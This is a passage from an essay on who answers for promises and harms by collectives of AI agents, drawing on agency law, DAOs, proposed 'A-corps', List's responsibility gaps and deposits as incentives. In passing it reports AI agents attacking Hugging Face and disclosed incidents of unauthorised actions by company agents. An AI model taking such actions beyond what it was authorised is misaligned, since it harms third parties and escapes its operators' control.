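Mill A is probably in the same position. The bakery set up the flour-buying collective to deal with mills, so the mill can treat the promise of ten tonnes a week as the bakery's. *How to Count AIs* (2026) reaches a similar result for the *A-corp*, its proposed legal identity for AI agents. People who authorised an A-corp to negotiate for them would be bound under agency law, the rules on when one party can bind another. If the collective had also falsely written "We check every order against our promises",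 the mill could complain to the bakery about that too, even though the sentence describes the collective, not the bakery.

A collective speaks only for itself if its words couldn't express any firm's position. Suppose that one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had written to the company, "We will stop at midnight." OpenAI hadn't authorised its agents to attack anyone, let alone to negotiate when to stop. If the attack had gone on until morning, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI over the attack, but it would be odd to accuse OpenAI of breaking its word. The promise would have belonged to the agents or to nobody. Since no agent was authorised to speak for the others, it would probably have bound at most the agent that wrote it.

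Responsibility for what such agents do is also unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents involving unauthorised actions, but *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) observes that nobody has attributed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests.

A collective that speaks only for itself can't currently be sued for what it says. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the law treats AI as property, which has no duties and therefore no direct liability, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that no AI system has yet become a legal person. The closest thing to a collective that can be sued in its own right is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run partly as software. A 2022 act allows the Marshall Islands to recognise a DAO as a legal person, and Wyoming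 has allowed people to form one as a limited liability company since 2021. This status belongs to the organisation and not to any autonomous system inside it, so if the flour buyers worked within a DAO, the mill would sue the DAO.

Even legal personhood might not let a collective make binding promises. Fourie distinguishes personhood from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by one's own actions. A child is a legal person and can own a house, but generally can't sign a contract to sell it. Similarly, a legislature could let an AI collective own money, so that courts could compensate its victims, without giving legal force to anything it says.

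### When nobody was careless

Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless. Suppose instead that the bakery had tested its collective for a year, the developers had followed every industry standard, and the agents had dropped Mill A because of an interaction that no one could have foreseen. If the mill has to show that somebody was negligent, it will lose and have to pay the miller's wages itself.

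Christian List, Pettit's co-author, worries about such cases, which he calls *responsibility gaps*. In a responsibility gap, something does harm for which a human would have been responsible, but neither that thing nor anyone else is held fully responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List takes an example from Pettit. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts didn't hold any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have filled the gap, and that AI systems might one day be responsible in the same way.

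List argues that an AI system can be responsible only if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the relevant information, and controls its choices. He adapts these conditions from Pettit. Having nobody else to blame isn't enough to make a system responsible, just as a hurricane isn't responsible for destroying a town even if no person is at fault. He says that early AI systems didn't come close to meeting these conditions, but he sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent it. He thinks of a group agent as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, in which case corporate responsibility is already a kind of AI responsibility.

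One of List's referees raised the difficulty that a company may be conversable only because its members are, while an AI system has no human members to get the ability from. List replies that different mechanisms could produce the same ability, and that what matters is whether the system as a whole responds to reasons. This is reasonable, but it means that the example of corporations can't show that any particular AI system is conversable, so the mill would have to find out by complaining and seeing what changed.

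As Fourie summarises his view, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that people only treat the corporation *as if* it had intentions. If he is right, treating an AI collective like a corporation would be no more than a useful convention. That would be enough to get the miller's wages paid, but it wouldn't give the mill any reason to resent the collective.

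List's practical proposal doesn't depend on settling this. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. This might require assets, guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. Where a system can't be made responsible, he suggests *strict liability*, under which its owner or operator pays for any harm it does even if nobody was at fault.

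Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral agents would be too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check their quality. He adds that a company's agreement to take over responsibility for a system works only because we already have rules for holding groups responsible, so AI doesn't need special ones.

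The law may not need the system to be a moral agent. List reports another comment from a referee, that private law judges negligence by an objective standard. A court could ask whether the collective acted unreasonably while serving the bakery's purposes and, if it did, make the bakery pay, much as employers often pay for harm their employees do at work. This seems the simplest solution for Mill A, because the court wouldn't need to decide whether the flour buyers had a point of view. This approach doesn't help when a collective isn't serving anybody's purposes.

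### Something to lose

The obvious objection to making the collective itself answerable is that it has nothing to pay damages with. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) considers what would happen if the law made a self-driving car a legal person. After a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

A collective with no lasting memory, reputation or assets is also less credible before anything has gone wrong. Ann's avowals were informative because she stood to lose something if she failed to live up to them. The collective loses nothing by breaking a promise, so the mill can't infer from the promise that the collective expects to keep it.

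Developers and lawmakers could supply what is missing. A ledger can preserve the promises. *How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, which could represent anything from one running copy of a model to a coalition of different models. An A-corp would still exist after all its original agents had gone, and victims could trace it to a responsible human. The mills could then keep a record of how often the A-corp broke its word, and somebody could guarantee its promises financially.

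The calculation for Ann also shows roughly how much money this would take. If the collective gains G from making a promise and loses a deposit L whenever it breaks one without an excuse, promising pays only if it breaks less than a fraction G/L of its promises in this way. Suppose a promise of regular orders earns the collective a discount worth €1,000. With a deposit of €3,000, promising would pay only if the collective broke fewer than one promise in three, and with a deposit of €10,000, fewer than one in ten. The mill could learn nothing from a deposit of €500, because the collective would come out ahead even if it broke every promise.

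This calculation assumes that the collective can't escape its record. If its owner could register a new A-corp after every broken promise, the old one's bad reputation would matter very little. Courts already *pierce* a company, holding its owners liable, when the owners have used it to evade their obligations. *How to Count AIs* suggests that courts should be especially ready to do this with A-corps, because AI systems are opaque and new ones are easy to create.

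The calculation also assumes that the loss affects whatever decides to make the promise. A language model doesn't depend on the deposit to live. If the bakery provided the money, its managers would notice the loss and might have the system repaired or replaced. The deposit would then show the bakery's confidence in its collective, as a manufacturer's guarantee shows confidence in a washing machine. The collective would have a stake of its own only if the balance influenced its decisions. For example, its developers might train it to protect the deposit, so that it checked the bakery's storage space before promising regular orders. An experimenter could test for this influence by raising the deposit and seeing whether the collective became more careful.

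Companies raise a similar problem. *Operational Agency* mentions a continuing debate about whether fines can deter an entity that has no body to imprison. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote, are more hopeful about artificial agents, suggesting that punishing one could teach others a lesson if they were intelligent enough, since companies pay close attention when another is punished. But the lost deposit would deter other flour-buying collectives only if they learned of it and had some reason to want to keep their own deposits.

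Even a deposit that worked perfectly as an incentive might not cover the harm. If Mill A had spent €40,000 on a new grain store because of the promise, €3,000 would cover only a small part of that. *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that limited liability already tempts companies to take risks at other people's expense. Similarly, a bakery could use its collective to make promises it wouldn't dare to make itself. Before building anything, the mill should ask the bakery to sign as well.
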